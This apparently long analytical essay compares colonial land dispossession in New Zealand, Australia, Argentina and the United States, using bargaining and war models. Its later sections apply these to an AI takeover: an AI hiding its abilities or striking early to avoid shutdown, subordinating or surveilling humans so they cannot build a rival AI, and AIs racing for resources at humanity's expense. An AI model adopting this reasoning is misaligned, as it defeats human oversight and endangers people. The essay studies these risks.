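New Zealand's South Island had a very different history from other parts of the country. It had few Māori, plenty of land and no large war over land after 1840. According to NZHistory's *Maori land loss, 1860-2000*, the Crown and a private colonizing company had bought nearly 99 percent of the island by 1865. In 1848 the Crown paid the Ngāi Tahu people just £2,000 for much of the middle of the island. It promised reserves but never provided enough land for them, and it did not settle the resulting claim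 until 1998.

Te Ara's *Māori land in the North Island, 1860–1939* shows that most Māori lived in the North Island and still controlled most of it at the beginning of the 1860s. Māori lost their land first in the South Island, where there was more of it per person. The small population there made it easier for the Crown to buy huge areas quickly and left fewer people to stop it.

War reached much of the North Island in the 1860s. Te Ara estimates that about 560 British and colonial soldiers, 250 of their Māori allies and 2,000 of their Māori opponents died in the New Zealand Wars. British taxpayers paid for many of the soldiers until London withdrew them, largely because of the expense. Military resistance made the land expensive to take, but it also gave the colonial government an excuse to confiscate it. The government initially took about 1 million hectares (2.5 million acres) and later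 returned some. According to NZHistory, the Waikato tribes lost almost all their land under an 1863 law, and some Māori who had stayed neutral or supported the government also lost land.

The courts then did more lasting damage than the army. From 1865 a new Native Land Court converted shared customary ownership into titles that individuals could sell. Māori had to attend hearings that were often far from home, and the survey alone could cost 20 to 25 percent of a block's value. At first the court named no more than ten owners on each title, and they could legally sell land that belonged to a much larger group. Some chiefs sold land to pay their debts to traders.

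In 1891, Māori still owned 10.8 million acres of the North Island, almost two-fifths of its area, according to the New Zealand House of Representatives' *Native Lands in the North Island* (1911). A 1920 newspaper report, *Maori Lands*, gives 7.1 million acres for 1911 and 4.8 million for 1920. By 1920, Māori owned about 8 percent of New Zealand as a whole, according to Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau*.

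The government itself cited abundance to defend these purchases, insisting, according to Keenan, that Māori had "far more than they could conceivably need". In 1891 Māori land in the North Island amounted to more than 250 acres for every Māori in the country, but much of it was remote, and few Māori communities still had even 50 acres a head. An expanding power can cite abundance to justify taking incumbents' land as easily as to justify leaving them alone.

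In New Zealand, treaty recognition slowed the dispossession of Māori and changed how the government went about it, but did not stop it. Māori received some payment, kept legal standing to bring claims, and held much of the North Island for half a century after 1840. By 1920, though, they had lost about 92 percent of New Zealand, close to the loss of about 94 percent that Farrell and colleagues' more conservative method gives for the United States.

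The loss of Aboriginal land in Australia is harder to date, because in law it happened when Britain claimed the continent, but in practice it took more than a century, as sheep and cattle owners moved inland. From 1836 New South Wales let people graze animals beyond the official limits of settlement for £10 a year. The graziers and the Aboriginal people already living there both wanted the grass and permanent water. The Aboriginal population of what is now Victoria fell from perhaps 10,000 in 1835 to about 2,000 in 1853, through disease, violence and the loss of food. Settlers had hardly touched most of the desert by then.

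Some Aboriginal communities in Australia's deserts stayed on their land well into the twentieth century. The High Court recognized Aboriginal land title in 1992, and Indigenous people now have legally recognized rights over roughly half of the continent. This is largely land that settlers didn't want. Most of it is remote, and Indigenous people often share it with ranchers.

In northern Australia, many Aboriginal people worked on the cattle ranches that had taken over their country. Ranchers needed them and paid them little or nothing beyond food, so families could often remain near their own land, but in a subordinate position. In 1966 a tribunal ruled that they should receive the same wages as white workers from the end of 1968. Many ranchers then replaced them with fences, trucks and helicopters, which were now cheaper, and made their families leave.

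### Argentina

In 1869 Argentina had fewer than two people per square mile. Its government controlled only part of the plains, and Mapuche, Ranquel and other Indigenous groups held much of the land farther south and west. Some raided ranches for cattle to sell in Chile. For decades the authorities found it easier to give several of these groups regular supplies of livestock and other goods in return for peace than to conquer them.

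Then the land became more valuable. Argentina was exporting large amounts of wool, and as sheep took over the better pastures near Buenos Aires, cattle owners looked for grazing land farther out. In 1876, a ship tested carrying refrigerated meat across the Atlantic. Conquest was also getting easier, because the army had repeating or fast-loading rifles and telegraph lines along the frontier. Argentina also had reason to hurry because Chile claimed parts of Patagonia.

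In 1878 Argentina's Congress approved a campaign to push the frontier south to the Río Negro. It planned to fund the campaign with bonds that investors could exchange for the conquered land, at 400 pesos for 2,500 hectares. The war minister, Julio Roca, led about 6,000 soldiers south in 1879 and reached the river within weeks. Officials counted more than 1,300 Indigenous fighters killed and more than 10,000 women, children and other noncombatants captured in the campaign. Campaigns continued until the last major leader in northern Patagonia, Valentín Sayhueque, surrendered in January 1885.

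Most of Argentina's railways were built after the conquest, so they are a poor explanation for it. The country had about 2,500 kilometers of track in 1880 and more than 9,000 in 1890. Investors were buying land that they expected to become profitable, and as on the American frontier, this expectation put incumbents in danger before the land was easy to use.

The bonds also show a limit to Candela and Geloso's explanation. Making the winners pay for a war prevents it only if the war costs more than the land is worth. Many of the people who stood to gain from this war helped pay for it, and it went ahead anyway. They didn't bear the whole burden, since taxpayers supported the army and soldiers took the risks. But at 16 centavos a hectare, investors could have paid considerably more and still made a profit.

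The buyers did not need the land to make a living either. Fewer than 400 of them received more than 8 million hectares under the 1878 law, an average of over 20,000 hectares each. People who could keep accumulating property had no reason to stop just because they already had plenty.

The army sent many captured men to sugar plantations in the north or made them serve in the armed forces. It gave women and children to families in Buenos Aires as servants. The captives' labor was useful, but they did it hundreds of miles from home, so it gave nobody a reason to let them keep their land.

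## The cost of force and the failure to keep agreements

Argentina had plenty of empty land both when it was buying peace on its southern frontier and when it sent its army there in 1879. By then, conquest took fewer resources and brought greater rewards. The United States also broke promises to Indigenous nations that it seemed able to keep without giving up much. The explanation starts with what each side could gain by fighting.

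### When fighting pays better than a deal

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, modeled the choice between buying land and taking it by force. According to the summary in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, each side first decides whether to press its claim or drop it. If both press their claims, they either make a deal or fight. Each side estimates what it would win by fighting, subtracts what the war would cost, and refuses any deal worth less than the result.

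Suppose a power and an incumbent both want the same 100 square miles, and the power has a 70 percent chance of winning a war for all of it. Whoever wins, the power would lose the equivalent of 20 square miles by fighting, and the incumbent would lose the equivalent of 10. The power can therefore expect 70 − 20 = 50 square miles from a war, and the incumbent 30 − 10 = 20. Both would prefer a deal that leaves the incumbent with anything between 20 and 50.

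If the expanding power's cost of fighting halves, it can expect a net 60 square miles from a war, so the most the incumbent can keep in a deal falls to 40. Avoiding war also saves the two sides less, the equivalent of 20 square miles instead of 30. If negotiating, surveying and policing a border costs them the equivalent of 25, a deal that was worth making before no longer is, even though neither side has become greedier and there is as much land elsewhere as before.

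The table adds two more cases. All amounts are in square miles of the disputed land.

| Case | Power's chance of winning | Power's cost of fighting | Incumbent's cost of fighting | What the incumbent can keep in a deal | Saved by avoiding war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70% | 20 | 10 | 20 to 50 | 30 |
| Force becomes cheaper for the power | 70% | 10 | 10 | 20 to 40 | 20 |
| The power weakens the incumbent first | 70% | 20 | 20 | 10 to 50 | 40 |
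| A rival power backs the incumbent | 40% | 20 | 10 | 50 to 80 | 30 |

Land elsewhere can still affect the result by making the disputed land less valuable. If it halved the value of these 100 square miles to the power, a war with the same monetary cost would cost the power the equivalent of 40 square miles instead of 20, and the power would settle for 30. But new land far from the market may hardly change the value of land close to it, as the wheat example showed.

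The third case comes from Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, which criticizes Anderson and McChesney's model for treating land deals as free exchange unless war breaks out. In the paper's own model, settlers choose how much violence to use before they make an offer, and the Indigenous group chooses how strongly to resist. The settlers use violence because it lowers the price they pay for land. If outside supporters make it easier for the group to resist, the settlers use less violence and pay more.

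In the table, weakening the incumbent makes a deal more likely because both sides save more by avoiding war. But the incumbent may end up with only 10 square miles. A frontier can therefore become more peaceful while its incumbents lose more land.

### Treaties, battles and the standing army

According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, Anderson and McChesney found that treaties between the United States and Indigenous nations far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties stopped.

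They explain the change mainly by who did the fighting. Militias consisted of farmers and tradesmen who risked their own lives and lost working time, so they had good reason to prefer a deal. A standing army consists of professionals whose "personal welfare increases with warfare", a phrase that the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* quotes from the article. Officers could win promotion in battle, and their departments could ask for larger budgets.

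Anderson took this further in a 1995 book. *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* (Birzer, 2017) reports his statistical estimates that the Mexican War of 1846–1848 led to almost 11 more battles a year with Indigenous nations, and the Civil War to about 25 more. Anderson also thought better communications had helped the army coordinate its attacks.

The timing fits this explanation poorly. The United States had a standing army long before the Mexican War, and the army had only about 2,000 more men just after the war than just before it. Windisch (2018) argues that Americans accepted the need for a standing army after an Indigenous confederacy destroyed an army in Ohio in 1791. The official list in *Named Campaigns* includes wars against the Creek in 1814 and the Seminole in 1817–1818 and 1835–1842.

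Besides changing the army, the Mexican War extended the United States to the Pacific and brought it into contact with nations it had hardly dealt with before. The California gold rush also began as the war was ending. Comparing battles before and after 1848 can't separate these causes. After the Civil War, the army shrank by about half between 1867 and 1876, although officers competing for fewer posts may have been even keener to fight.

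Militias did not always pay for their own operations. History News Network's *When Numbers Make Bad History* points out that settler paramilitaries used federal money to raid Indigenous villages. If so, settlers could pass the cost of fighting on to the federal government even without a professional army to fight for them.

A bigger problem with counting treaties as trades is that the expulsion of the Cherokee, which rested on a treaty, counts as peaceful. Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, agrees with Anderson and McChesney that the United States took few acres by direct force, but he sees raid and trade as the ends of a continuum, with threats, fraud and pressure in between. He thinks the colonizers generally chose the cheapest mixture of these, and would have been more brutal if brutality had cost less.

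Kades's view fits the evidence better than the claim that trade gave way to raiding around 1840. The counts show that fighting became more common, but they don't show that incumbents were safe when it was rare. This criticism doesn't refute Anderson and McChesney's central idea, though, because force that is easier to use can hurt an incumbent whether or not anyone uses it.

### Who decides and who pays

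So far the example has treated the power as a single decision-maker that bears the costs of its own wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes this case from one in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. The peace in Acadia may have lasted partly because the settlers there couldn't pass the costs of war on to others.

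In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote to a judge in the Southwest Territory that it made no sense to risk an Indian war "merely to gratify a few intruders". The other inhabitants, he wrote, would have to pay taxes amounting to a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He thought it would be cheaper and more just to send troops against the intruders.

Suppose settlers make the decision in the example but bear only a twentieth of the cost of war, equivalent to 1 square mile instead of 20. They can then expect a net gain of 69 square miles from fighting, so they would refuse any deal that left the incumbent with more than 31, even though their country as a whole would do better to accept a deal that left the incumbent with 45 than to fight.

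Settlers could start a war without a vote in favor of it. A family could build a cabin on Indigenous land, and if someone died in the dispute that followed, the neighbors would demand protection. The government then had to choose between evicting its own citizens and defending them. It didn't need the land around the cabin, but evicting the family could lose votes, while defending them would not.

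By 1841, Congress had gone from letting the army remove squatters to letting squatters buy the public land they occupied, and in 1862 it began giving away homesteads. Each concession gave the next family more reason to expect that the government would eventually accept their squatting.

A stronger national government might have restrained the settlers, and some Americans wanted one partly for that reason. Ablavsky (2014) explains in *The Savage Constitution* that the national government of the 1780s could not control squatters, states or Native nations. James Madison's supporters blamed states for interfering with federal treaties, while Alexander Hamilton's supporters thought the army was too weak to intimidate Indigenous nations. The Constitution gave the federal government more power both to enforce its treaties and to break them.

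The state shared responsibility with settlers for going to war. Kades cites the economist Douglas Allen, who argues that giving land away was a cheap way to hold contested territory, because the homesteaders served as a rough border militia. The Pacific Railroad Act of 1862 committed the government to ending Indigenous title along the route "as rapidly as may be". By then railroad companies also stood to gain from a conquest that taxpayers would finance.

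### Why a growing power can't guarantee its promises

A bargain can fail even if everyone who gains from a war also bears the burden of fighting it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer an agreement to war, but at least one would later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

Suppose a territory yields 1 unit of value a year. Both sides value each year's yield at 90 percent of the previous year's, so the territory is worth 10 units. The incumbent would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20 percent chance from next year on, because the expanding power is growing. A war costs each side 1 unit, and the winner keeps the territory for good.

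If the incumbent fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 units. If it waits, at best it keeps everything this year. Next year a war would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 unit to it, so the expanding power can demand 90 percent of the territory and the incumbent will accept. Waiting is worth at most 1.9 units, so the incumbent does better by attacking now.

Yet both sides would prefer a permanent deal in which the incumbent kept 65 percent. That would be worth 6.5 units to the incumbent and 3.5 to the power, which can expect only 2 from a war this year. But the power will be able to get 90 percent next year, and nothing will stop it from demanding that share.

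In Fearon's notation, the weakening side attacks early if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the growing side's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the weakening side's cost of war, and *δ* is the value of next year relative to this one. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.42 and the right-hand side is 0.01. The weakening side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even though neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions.

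Most frontiers changed more gradually than this. The white population of the United States grew from under 3 million in 1780 to about 38 million in 1870. An officer who sincerely promised a nation its land in 1795 could not bind voters who were not yet born and who would be much stronger than he was.

Abundant land made this worse, because settlers who farmed empty land had children, paid taxes and attracted more immigrants. The United States therefore became stronger even when it left incumbents alone. An incumbent might be glad when settlers went elsewhere first, but it would then face a much larger population when they returned.

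#### Losing land one treaty at a time

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, offers an explanation for why so many nations signed treaties even though a weakening side should sometimes fight early. In the model, two states divide territory, and each state's current share determines its chance of winning a future war. In each period, one state proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or fights.

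War never happens as long as the states can transfer land in small enough pieces and each piece changes the military odds only a little. The stronger state demands as much land as the weaker state will give up without fighting. The loss makes the weaker state weaker still, so it accepts another demand in the next period. Fearon calls this gradual taking of land "salami tactics".

The two states settle on a stable border if extra territory adds little military strength, but if it adds a lot, the state that starts out larger gradually takes all or nearly all of the smaller one's land. An incumbent can therefore lose almost all its land through a series of agreements, each of which was better than fighting at the time.

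The model fits the repeated cessions in the United States fairly well. Some modern counties lie on land that changed hands through as many as five treaties, laws or executive orders. But the model assumes both sides know the odds and foresee where each concession leads. Indigenous leaders often had to negotiate without knowing how many settlers were coming, and the government sometimes chose which leaders to negotiate with.

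Some treaties included safeguards against further demands. The 1868 treaty with the Sioux required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any agreement giving up more land. Only about a tenth signed the 1876 agreement that took the Black Hills, but Congress enforced it anyway. The 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche had a similar safeguard. When Congress opened their reservation without enough valid signatures, the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that Congress could override a treaty with an Indigenous nation, which meant that the United States could not make treaty promises its own courts would enforce against a later Congress.

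Fearon notes that a growing state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of the source of its strength. A country that is gaining on its neighbor could hand over territory to give the neighbor less reason to attack. To do this, the United States would have had to limit its own population or keep its settlers near the coast. Britain tried a similar limit on settlement in 1763.

### What rival empires were worth to incumbents

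In the table, a rival's support reduces the power's chance of winning from 70 to 40 percent, so the incumbent can keep between 50 and 80 square miles instead of 20 to 50. The rival can have this effect without fighting if it makes the power believe that it might fight, or supplies enough weapons to make a war harder to win.

France and Britain both needed Indigenous allies in North America, and many Indigenous nations got gifts, guns and better trading terms by dealing with both. France lost to Britain and, in the 1763 Treaty of Paris, gave up its claims east of the Mississippi, apart from New Orleans. British commanders had already begun to cut back on gifts and gunpowder, since they no longer had to compete with France for allies.

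Several nations went to war that spring and captured eight British forts. In October Britain issued a proclamation that reserved the land west of the Appalachians for Indigenous nations and allowed only the Crown to buy it. Officials had been planning such a policy before the war, but the fighting made it more urgent. The incumbents still had some bargaining power after the French left, because they could make settlement very expensive.

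The protection lasted only until Britain and its colonists fell out. New World Encyclopedia's *Indian Wars* says that Britain handed its Indigenous allies' land to the United States in 1783 without telling those allies. The Americans at first treated these nations as conquered peoples, but they couldn't enforce this and went back to buying land. British garrisons remained at Detroit and other posts until 1796, which helped the nations keep hoping for British support.

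Kades shows why a second buyer mattered too. Suppose two Americans can each resell land for $3 an acre. They pay $1 an acre if they bid against each other and 2 cents if they agree not to. Each is tempted to break the agreement by outbidding the other, which would benefit the sellers. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court removed the temptation by confirming that only the United States could buy Indigenous land.

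Indigenous leaders understood how such a rule would harm them. In 1793 a confederacy of nations told American negotiators that it was free to sell land "whenever, and to whomever we please". But as Kades points out, that freedom was worth nothing without another willing buyer. Britain respected its treaty with the United States and made no offers.

Britain's last major effort on behalf of its allies came in the War of 1812. During the peace talks, it asked for a separate Indigenous territory south of the Great Lakes, then dropped the demand. The final treaty still required the United States to restore the land its Indigenous opponents had held in 1811. This should have helped the Creek, whom Andrew Jackson had forced to cede about 23 million acres in 1814. But the United States kept the land, and Britain was unwilling to fight another war over it.

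Treaty terms began to worsen in the 1820s, according to Spirling's analysis of their wording. Britain's withdrawal is a plausible reason, especially as Spain also gave up Florida in those years. But the settler population was growing quickly and cotton was becoming more profitable, so we can't attribute the whole change to the loss of allies.

Having a powerful ally could also make an incumbent a target. One of Jackson's aims in 1814 was to separate the Creeks from Spanish Florida, where they could get British and Spanish weapons. Part of the land he took belonged to Creeks who had fought on his side. He had little reason to fear them on their own, but he feared what they might do with foreign help.

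### When humans could build a rival AI

Humans might be able to create such an ally by building a second superintelligence to rival the first. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives this possibility as a reason for an AI to kill us. He adds that people would try to evade any surveillance meant to stop them.

Abundant resources would not stop people from building a rival AI, and an AI with ten galaxies has more to lose to a rival than an AI with one planet. This threat gives the AI a reason to take away humanity's ability to build AI, but that need not involve killing anyone. Subordinating people would be enough if the AI could keep them away from advanced chips.

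The researcher Carl Shulman gave the earlier reply that an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to each human. He estimated that running them would take little energy compared with what the human body uses, and pointed out that the same machines could maintain people's homes and infrastructure.

Guards that used 100 watts per person, about as much as a human body uses, would need 0.8 trillion watts for 8 billion people. That is about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. Shulman is clearly right that the expense is negligible for an AI that controls the solar system.

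The same guards would use about 4 percent of the energy humanity uses today. They would also have to run on the hardware available at the time, and an advanced AI chip now draws around 1,000 watts. One chip per person would raise the total to roughly 40 percent. An AI that had just taken over might therefore find it hard to guard everyone, though it could do so easily later.

An AI probably wouldn't need to watch everyone. With current methods, training an advanced AI takes large data centers and chips that only a few factories can make, so an AI could watch those instead. This would become less reliable if people found ways to build powerful AI with much less computing power. It would also fail if the AI didn't yet control every country that had chips.

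Humans may be in the most danger while they can still resist. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could manage the threat from humans with little effort, but he expects that a weaker one might kill many people during a takeover. It might carry out threats to make governments back down, or have no reliable way to disarm people without killing them. AIs fighting each other could also have reasons to seize human resources quickly.

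A negotiated peace at this stage would face Fearon's commitment problem. Suppose an AI offers to leave humanity with Earth if we let it expand into space. We could still shut it down today, but perhaps not after it had built factories on the Moon. It would then keep its promise only if it still wanted to. People who expected this would have a reason to shut it down first, and an AI that expected a shutdown would have a reason to hide its abilities or strike early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar argument about countries, which might attack a rival before it develops superintelligence.

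An AI might be able to make more believable promises than a nineteenth-century government. Its developers could perhaps inspect its goals, and it might pass a commitment on to its successors more reliably than Congress could. But people would need a way to verify that the commitment would last once the AI no longer needed their consent. Without one, they would be safer keeping some control over the chips and power stations the AI needs to grow.

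## What delay costs during early growth

The chips and power stations that people control today are a negligible part of what an AI could eventually have, but they would be nearly all it could use in its first months. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. In his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the researcher Damon Binder estimates that solar panels on all the world's land could supply about 6,000 terawatts. The Sun gives off 380 trillion terawatts.

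If an AI took over and left each of 8 billion people a kilowatt, they would use 8 terawatts in total. That is 44 percent of today's supply, 0.13 percent of what solar panels covering all of Earth's land could produce, and one part in 48 trillion of the Sun's output. The AI would have to decide what to do with people while it still had 18 terawatts, but the argument from abundance relies on the Sun's output.

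### What a bigger start buys

If an economy doubles at a steady pace, starting with twice as much puts it one doubling ahead. It then reaches every later size one doubling time sooner. A start that is larger by a fraction *x* gains

*T* × ln(1 + *x*)/ln(2)

where *T* is the doubling time. For 10 percent more, this is about 0.14 of a doubling time, or four days if output doubles every month.

The same arithmetic shows how much leaving some energy to the incumbent delays an AI's growth. An AI that reserves 8 of its 18 terawatts for people has 10 left to grow with, which sets it back by ln(1.8)/ln(2), or 0.85 of a doubling time. That is about ten months if its economy doubles every year and 26 days if it doubles every month. The setback doesn't grow over time, even though people keep using the energy, because their 8 terawatts become a shrinking share of the supply. Even an AI that gave up 90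 percent of its initial supply would be only 3.3 doubling times behind.

Early-growth discounting means that resources available now are worth far more than equal resources later, because their owner can reinvest them while growth is fast. If output doubles every year, one machine can become about a thousand in ten years, so a machine that arrives in ten years is worth about a thousandth as much as one today.

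Discounting during early growth would change what people build. At today's real interest rate of about 5 percent, it makes sense to buy equipment that lasts for decades. But as Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would do most of its work when it hardly mattered. He expects such an economy to use cheap equipment that wears out quickly. His design for a fast-growing power supply uses thin plastic-film solar panels that last one year instead of 25.

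Exponential growth can make early resources look more important than they are. If an AI's resources double every month, waiting a month halves what it has on any given date while it is still growing. But growth has to stop eventually. Once the AI is using all the matter and energy it can reach, it has the same amount as if it hadn't waited, though it got there a month later. How much the AI loses by sparing people therefore depends on how much it minds the delay.

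### How fast an AI economy could grow

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that national economies have recently doubled roughly every 30 years. Growth is this slow partly because a country can build more factories but can't build the workers to staff them. AI that could do every human job, including physical work through robots, would remove that limit.

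*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the economy could then grow, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, a steelworks buys electricity and machinery, and a machinery factory buys steel. From these quantities, and from how much equipment each industry uses and wears out, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. Robots and computers count as more equipment for the system to make. With 2017 production methods and all output reinvested, he finds that the economy would double about once a year. If half the output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months.

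*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of 9 months to 1.2 years after accounting for the time it takes to build factories and the rising cost of mining. It suggests that better use of known methods could cut this to between four and eight months. For example, cheap robot labor would make it worth returning to some older methods that use less machinery. The paper also calculates that a lightweight solar power system could double in ten days to a month, but this limit applies only to energy, and it suggests that robots and chips might hold the rest of the economy back. One commenter on the series got a doubling time of about five weeks by imagining factories at a fifth of normal size, since most industrial processes run faster at smaller scales.

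These figures are estimates of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, not of when one will exist. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that they are implicitly predicting full automation won't happen, and they may be right.

He also expects a slow start, because today's economy makes few robots and many things that robots don't need. Even after AI could do all human work, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Investors would meanwhile outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. So for several years, human industry might make up most of what an AI can use.

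An AI gives up more by sparing people if doing so slows growth itself. By Binder's figures, automated factories running around the clock would double every 10 or 11 months with fossil fuels, but every 18 months with only solar and batteries. Growing from 18 terawatts to 6,000 takes a little over eight doublings. The first eight would take about five years longer if the AI gave up fossil fuels to protect the climate.

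### A patient power with no rivals

If an AI has no rivals and values having a star in a billion years as much as having one today, it loses only the resources that pass out of its reach during a month when it waits that long.

Delay permanently loses some resources. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, which limits how far we can ever reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are up to 16.5 billion light-years away today. That limit shrinks by about one light-year a year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of the reachable volume lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion. The Sun should shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so the same month wastes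 a similar share of its remaining light.

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach, which agrees with Ord's rate. At that rate, the ten-month delay in the kilowatt example would lose about a sixth of a billionth, and the five-year delay from giving up fossil fuels would lose about one billionth.

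Ord assumes the standard model of cosmology and warns that his figures may not hold if the expansion of space stops accelerating. The proportional loss is nearly the same whether the AI's spacecraft travel at 2 percent of the speed of light or much faster. Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush, since a civilization could wait 50 million years and lose only about 1 percent of what it could reach. If a year's delay improved its chance of success by one part in 5 billion, that gain would offset the loss from waiting.

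A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research objected that a billionth of the reachable galaxies can still be a whole galaxy. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach and that we lose three a year, so a month's delay would put about a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars, out of reach. An AI that weighed those stars against eight billion people might choose the stars. Greenblatt replied that he means an AI that cares enough to give up that share of its resources, however large the absolute amount.

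### An impatient power

Now suppose the AI still has no rivals but discounts the future at 5 percent a year. Getting everything a month later costs it

1 − 1.05^(−1/12)

or about 0.4 percent of the total value. That is more than 200 million times what the patient AI loses. A motive just strong enough to give up a billionth of the total would fall short by a factor of about four million.

An AI could come to prefer immediate rewards if its developers trained it mostly on tasks with quick rewards. Dhoot and colleagues found that their models shifted toward immediate rewards even though they were being trained for something else. An AI that expects a 5 percent chance each year of losing everything also has a reason to prefer resources now, even if it cares about the distant future as much as the present.

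Greenblatt says a small motive could fail if a month's delay reduces a reward's value to an AI by much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of only 0.0012 percent a year is enough to reach one part in a million. At that rate, it would take almost 60,000 years to halve the reward's value, so even an AI far more patient than any human institution could lose that much from a month's delay.

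Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from seizing power if much of the value has faded by the time it succeeds, and it has more reason to accept a deal that gives it resources now. Suppose a takeover is certain to work but would take five years. An AI that values each year half as much as the year before would value the prize at about 3 percent of its full worth, so it would do better to accept 4 percent of the resources today.

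This is a good reason to worry less about very impatient AIs, but only a weak one for slightly impatient AIs. An AI that discounts at 5 percent a year would still value the same takeover at 78 percent of its full value. It would have nearly as much reason to seize power as a patient AI, and much more reason to object to a month's delay afterwards.

### A power in a race

Rivalry can make delay expensive even for a perfectly patient power. Suppose two equal powers are growing at the same speed and will divide everything within reach in proportion to their size. If one of them waits for a time *d* while the other keeps growing, the one that waited ends up with a share of

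1/(1 + 2^(*d*/*T*))

If two powers of equal size both double every month and one stops growing for a month, its share of their combined size falls from a half to a third, because its rival is then twice as large. If doubling takes a year, the same pause reduces its share only to 48.6 percent. The table compares these results with those for other growth rates.

| Doubling time | Head start from 10% more resources | Time for eight doublings | Share of a power that waits a month |
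|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years (recent national economies) | 4 years | 240 years | 49.95% |
| 1 year | 50 days | 8 years | 48.6% |
| 6 months | 25 days | 4 years | 47.1% |
| 1 month | 4 days | 8 months | 33.3% |
| 10 days | 33 hours | 80 days | 11% |

Fast early growth alone doesn't mean that an AI loses much by sparing people. A patient AI with no rivals loses one part in 60 billion from a month's delay, whether it doubles every ten days or every 30 years. Early resources become worth fighting over when the AI is also impatient, or when somebody else will take whatever it doesn't reach first.

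Delay may do less harm than the table suggests, because powers that fall behind can copy the leader's technology. Forethought considers this the best reason to doubt that one country could outgrow all the others. Powers that trade also help each other grow.

But a race could be harsher too, because growth might speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought describes this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

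where *Y*₀ is the size at the start and *k* sets how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose two powers each start at size 1 and *k* is one-twelfth per month. If one of them waits for the first month, it has 48 percent of the combined total when it starts growing. After 11 months it has 33 percent, and two weeks later it has 25 percent. With steady exponential growth its share would have stopped falling at the end of the first month. No real economy could follow this equation for long, since it predicts infinite output after a year, but it shows how a small delay can keep getting more expensive.

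RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AI that reinforces itself and becomes lasting dominance. Space could help make a lead last. Forethought points out that a country temporarily ahead could claim the solar system's resources and would keep them after other countries caught up with its technology. The country might get more than its share if being first brought extra advantages, though Forethought leaves open whether it would. Untouched resources in space can therefore make a race on Earth more urgent.

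### Races between AIs

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. He argues that developing a couple of days faster gains AIs as a whole almost nothing, but can give one of them a much larger share. An AI at war might therefore strip resources from humans, or grow in ways that kill them, even if it would rather not. He considers this more likely than an AI killing everyone out of complete indifference to people.

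With doubling every month, a two-day lead raises a power's share from 50 percent to only 51.2 percent, and with doubling every ten days, to 53.5 percent. So Christiano's argument holds only if growth is even faster or a slight advantage decides who wins. A slight advantage can decide a war, since the side that is ready first may destroy the other's factories.

Soares doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the race would end soon and the winner would not need to hurry, but people would still have to survive the race.

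Rival AIs could also agree to split the energy needed to spare people. Suppose two equal AIs have 9 terawatts each and both want to leave humanity its 8. If each gives up 4, both have 5 left to grow with, and each still ends up with half of everything. But if one gives up all 8, it has 1 terawatt left against its rival's 9 and ends up with a tenth. Each AI would therefore prefer that the other give up the energy. Each would also need a way to check that the other wasn't secretly using the energy set aside for people.

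Greenblatt accepts that an industrial race could override a small motive to keep people alive, but only if the AIs can't coordinate and sparing people would take a substantial share of any one AI's resources. Those conditions are most likely to hold at the beginning. In the example, people need 44 percent of the energy supply at first, but after eight doublings they need less than 0.2 percent, and either AI could meet everyone's needs without losing its place in the race.

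Countries that control automated economies would face similar pressure. Binder calculates that if output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. He thinks a ban on such growth would be hard to maintain, because any country that broke it would soon be much richer than the rest. A government might take land, water or electricity from its own citizens to avoid falling behind, even if no AI had seized power.

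### Settler booms and the California gold rush

Frontier settlement could also grow very quickly. In *Replenishing the Earth* (2009), the historian James Belich describes how English-speaking settlement in the American West, Australia and elsewhere came in booms that usually lasted five to fifteen years. During a boom, a region's settler population at least doubled in a decade. Much of the economy consisted of building farms, towns and railways, with borrowed money, for settlers still arriving. Then credit dried up, the boom collapsed, and the survivors turned to exporting goods such as grain, wool or timber.

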